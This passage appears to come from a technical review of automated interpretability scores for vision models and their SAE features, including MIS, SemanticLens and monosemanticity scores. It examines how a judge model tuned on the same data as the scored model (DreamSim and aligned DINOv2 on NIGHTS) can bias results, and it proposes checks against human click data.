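Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. The differences came mainly from the least interpretable units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in every model. Units in deeper and wider layers tended to score higher. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) brought no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but raised the average in a ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

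More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54 in the paper's figure and −0.50 in its text. The six-model human study found a similar but non-significant trend. The correlation across 835 models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the larger sample doesn't remove any bias in how the MIS scores different models.

The team also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell as accuracy improved. They hypothesize that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. A higher MIS for aligned DINOv2 might therefore mean only that its features had become simpler, since they looked less visually rich than the original's and the model was less accurate.

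### When the judge and the model share their training

The MIS measures similarity with DreamSim, according to both the paper and the Brendel Group's page of interactive figures, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. DreamSim was tuned on NIGHTS, and Sundaram and colleagues tuned DINOv2 on the same dataset with the same loss. Using the MIS to compare DINOv2 before and after that tuning would therefore be partly circular.

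If the figures below refer to the same triplets, tuning must have brought DINOv2's answers on NIGHTS closer to DreamSim's. DreamSim agrees with people 96.2 percent of the time, the original DINOv2 86.8 percent and the aligned version 95.5 percent. Because each triplet has only two possible answers, DreamSim gives the same answer as the original at most 90.6 percent of the time, and the same answer as the aligned version at least 91.7 percent of the time.

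An extreme case shows how this could inflate the score. Suppose we used a model's own embeddings to judge the similarity of the images that activate its features. If two embeddings of length 1 both have a component of 0.7 along some direction, that direction alone contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to their cosine similarity. The images furthest along a direction therefore tend to count as similar, whether the direction represents "animal" or is a rotated axis that nobody could name. A judge tuned on the same data as the model is not identical to it, but it brings the comparison closer to this extreme.

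When DreamSim scores a unit in GoogLeNet, which learned from category labels, it only stands in for a person comparing photographs. DreamSim will sometimes be wrong, but there is no particular reason for its mistakes to match the way GoogLeNet groups images, so its resemblance to human vision is not itself the problem. The tests of the score against people support this use, because none of the models in them had been tuned on NIGHTS.

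With aligned DINOv2, however, the judge and the model could make the same mistakes. DreamSim responds to patterns that people ignore, as its weakness against adversarial pixel changes showed. If tuning on NIGHTS also made DINOv2 sensitive to some of these patterns, a feature that detected one could get a high MIS even though a person might see nothing in common among the same images. A rise in the MIS after tuning could then reflect more understandable features, more shared errors, or both, and the existing validation can't separate the two causes.

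Repeating the scoring with other similarity metrics would partly address this problem. One option is DreamSim's ensemble before tuning. If aligned DINOv2 scored higher than the original only with the tuned ensemble, the gain would probably be an artefact. DISTS would be another useful check because its features come from an older network, VGG16, although it predicts human scores for individual units less well.

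The bias could instead lower the scores of AligNet models. Tuning on NIGHTS weakens a model's agreement with people about broad categories, so DreamSim, which was tuned on NIGHTS, may underrate a feature that groups lizards with dogs.

The human results for aligned DINOv2 don't have this problem, because Colin and colleagues scored people's clicks against the features' heatmaps. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimising for an automated score could produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand. Their warning is about training a model directly on the score, but tuning it on the judge's training data could have a similar effect.

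### Other scores based on image similarity

In an earlier attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce in several layers of an image classifier. They used it to answer the same forced-choice questions as people, choosing the photograph that most closely matched any one of the nine images that activated the unit most strongly. They checked how well these answers predicted people's choices for units in ResNet-50.

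Agreement was highest in the early layers, where the area under the curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). It was weaker in later layers, so the team did most of their further analysis on an early one. The features tested in aligned models probably come from a late layer, where LPIPS is least useful.

Because the automated choices were often all correct, the team preferred a simpler measure, the average similarity between a unit's five most activating images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) later developed this idea in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They crop a neuron's most activating images to the relevant region, embed the crops with a large pretrained model such as CLIP, and define the neuron's clarity as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings.

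They measure polysemanticity by splitting the crops into two clusters, adding up the embeddings in each, and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Both measures are needed because neurons with equal clarity can be hard to understand for different reasons. The values below are for two invented neurons with large sets of images:

| Neuron | Similarity within clusters | Similarity between clusters | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
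|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats' ears and wheel rims | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One loose theme | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In user studies with more than 218 people, the SemanticLens measures correlated with human judgments at above 0.74. The measures were often better than participants at finding the odd one out among three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the measures can be more reliable than people, and note that online workers often rush. But if an automated measure detects a common theme that attentive people can't see, its score no longer estimates how well people understand the neuron.

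The SemanticLens comparison of pretrained models found clearer neurons in ResNets than in vision transformers. It also found that a more accurate ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer neurons than the standard version, which is the opposite of the general trend in the MIS results. Both results can be right, since a correlation of about −0.5 allows many exceptions. They could also differ because the SemanticLens comparison used only the second-to-last layer, whereas the MIS averages covered nearly all layers.

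SemanticLens would avoid part of the circularity if its judge model had not been trained on NIGHTS. But DINOv2 is one of the judges that Dreyer and colleagues tested, and using it to score its own features would be circular in another way.

For SAE features, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a monosemanticity score. This score also averages the similarity between pairs of images, but it uses a large and varied set of images instead of only the top few, and it gives more weight to images that activate the feature more strongly. Moderate responses to unrelated images, such as the cages in VGG-16's "animal" dimension, therefore lower the score.

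### Tests against annotated concepts

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to distrust such scores for vision SAEs. Klotz and colleagues first tested whether a score can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one or from random activations. They used photographs that people had already annotated, including bird pictures labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". The average monosemanticity score differed little across the three conditions.

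This may be partly because the score has no fixed zero point. If activations are random, the weighted average is roughly the average similarity of all the images in the dataset, which can be high when they all show birds. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was designed for individual features, so their result is mainly a reason for caution about averaging it over a whole SAE, but comparing aligned and unaligned models would require such an average.

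Their alternative has two parts. The first looks for up to three SAE features that together fire on the images with a given annotation and not on the others. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and checks whether the matching features switch on or off as they should. Both measures fell sharply for untrained SAEs and random activations, and the second measure fell almost to zero.

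The second part can expose a match that exists only because two things tend to occur together. For one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. However, the method gives a feature no credit for representing something the annotators didn't label, even if people would recognise it at once.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with one that uses a language model. They divided images into a grid, captioned each square, and gave the language model the captions and the feature's activation in each square. The model proposed a description of what the feature represents, then predicted the feature's activations in other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

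Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, the language-model score and the monosemanticity score showed no clear relationship. The combination with the highest language-model score, 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of only 0.001. The one with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had a language-model score of 0.16. Either at least one of the scores is a poor guide to interpretability in these cases, or they measure different aspects of it.

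The human evidence isn't enough to show which to prefer. The language-model score had a correlation of 0.62 with scores from human participants, but this estimate is based on 14 images and two features, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

### Scoring an aligned model

No published study appears to have computed any of these scores on a model tuned to human similarity judgments. Both 2026 studies used DINOv2, but only in its original form, and none of the 835 models in the MIS comparison seems to have been tuned this way.

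A second source of bias is that most of these scores compare whole images, while the human experiments test features that fire on patches. Two photographs that both contain a dog's collar may otherwise differ completely, so a collar detector can get a low score even if people find the collar at once. This may help explain why the monosemanticity scores of Chiaburu and colleagues, whose SAEs work on patches, never exceeded 0.11, when scores for SAEs trained on whole-image embeddings had ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. If tuning makes DINOv2's features more local, a whole-image score could fall even as people's clicks become more accurate. Cropping the images, as SemanticLens does, should reduce this bias.

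Researchers could measure both biases using the features that people have already tested. They could compute an automated score for each feature in the original and aligned DINOv2, then compare features from the two models that received equal scores. If people clicked less accurately on the aligned model's features, the score would be overrating that model, as the circularity argument predicts, and if they clicked more accurately, the score would be underrating it. Colin and colleagues have also collected clicks for five other models, which researchers could use to see how much such errors vary between models not tuned on NIGHTS.
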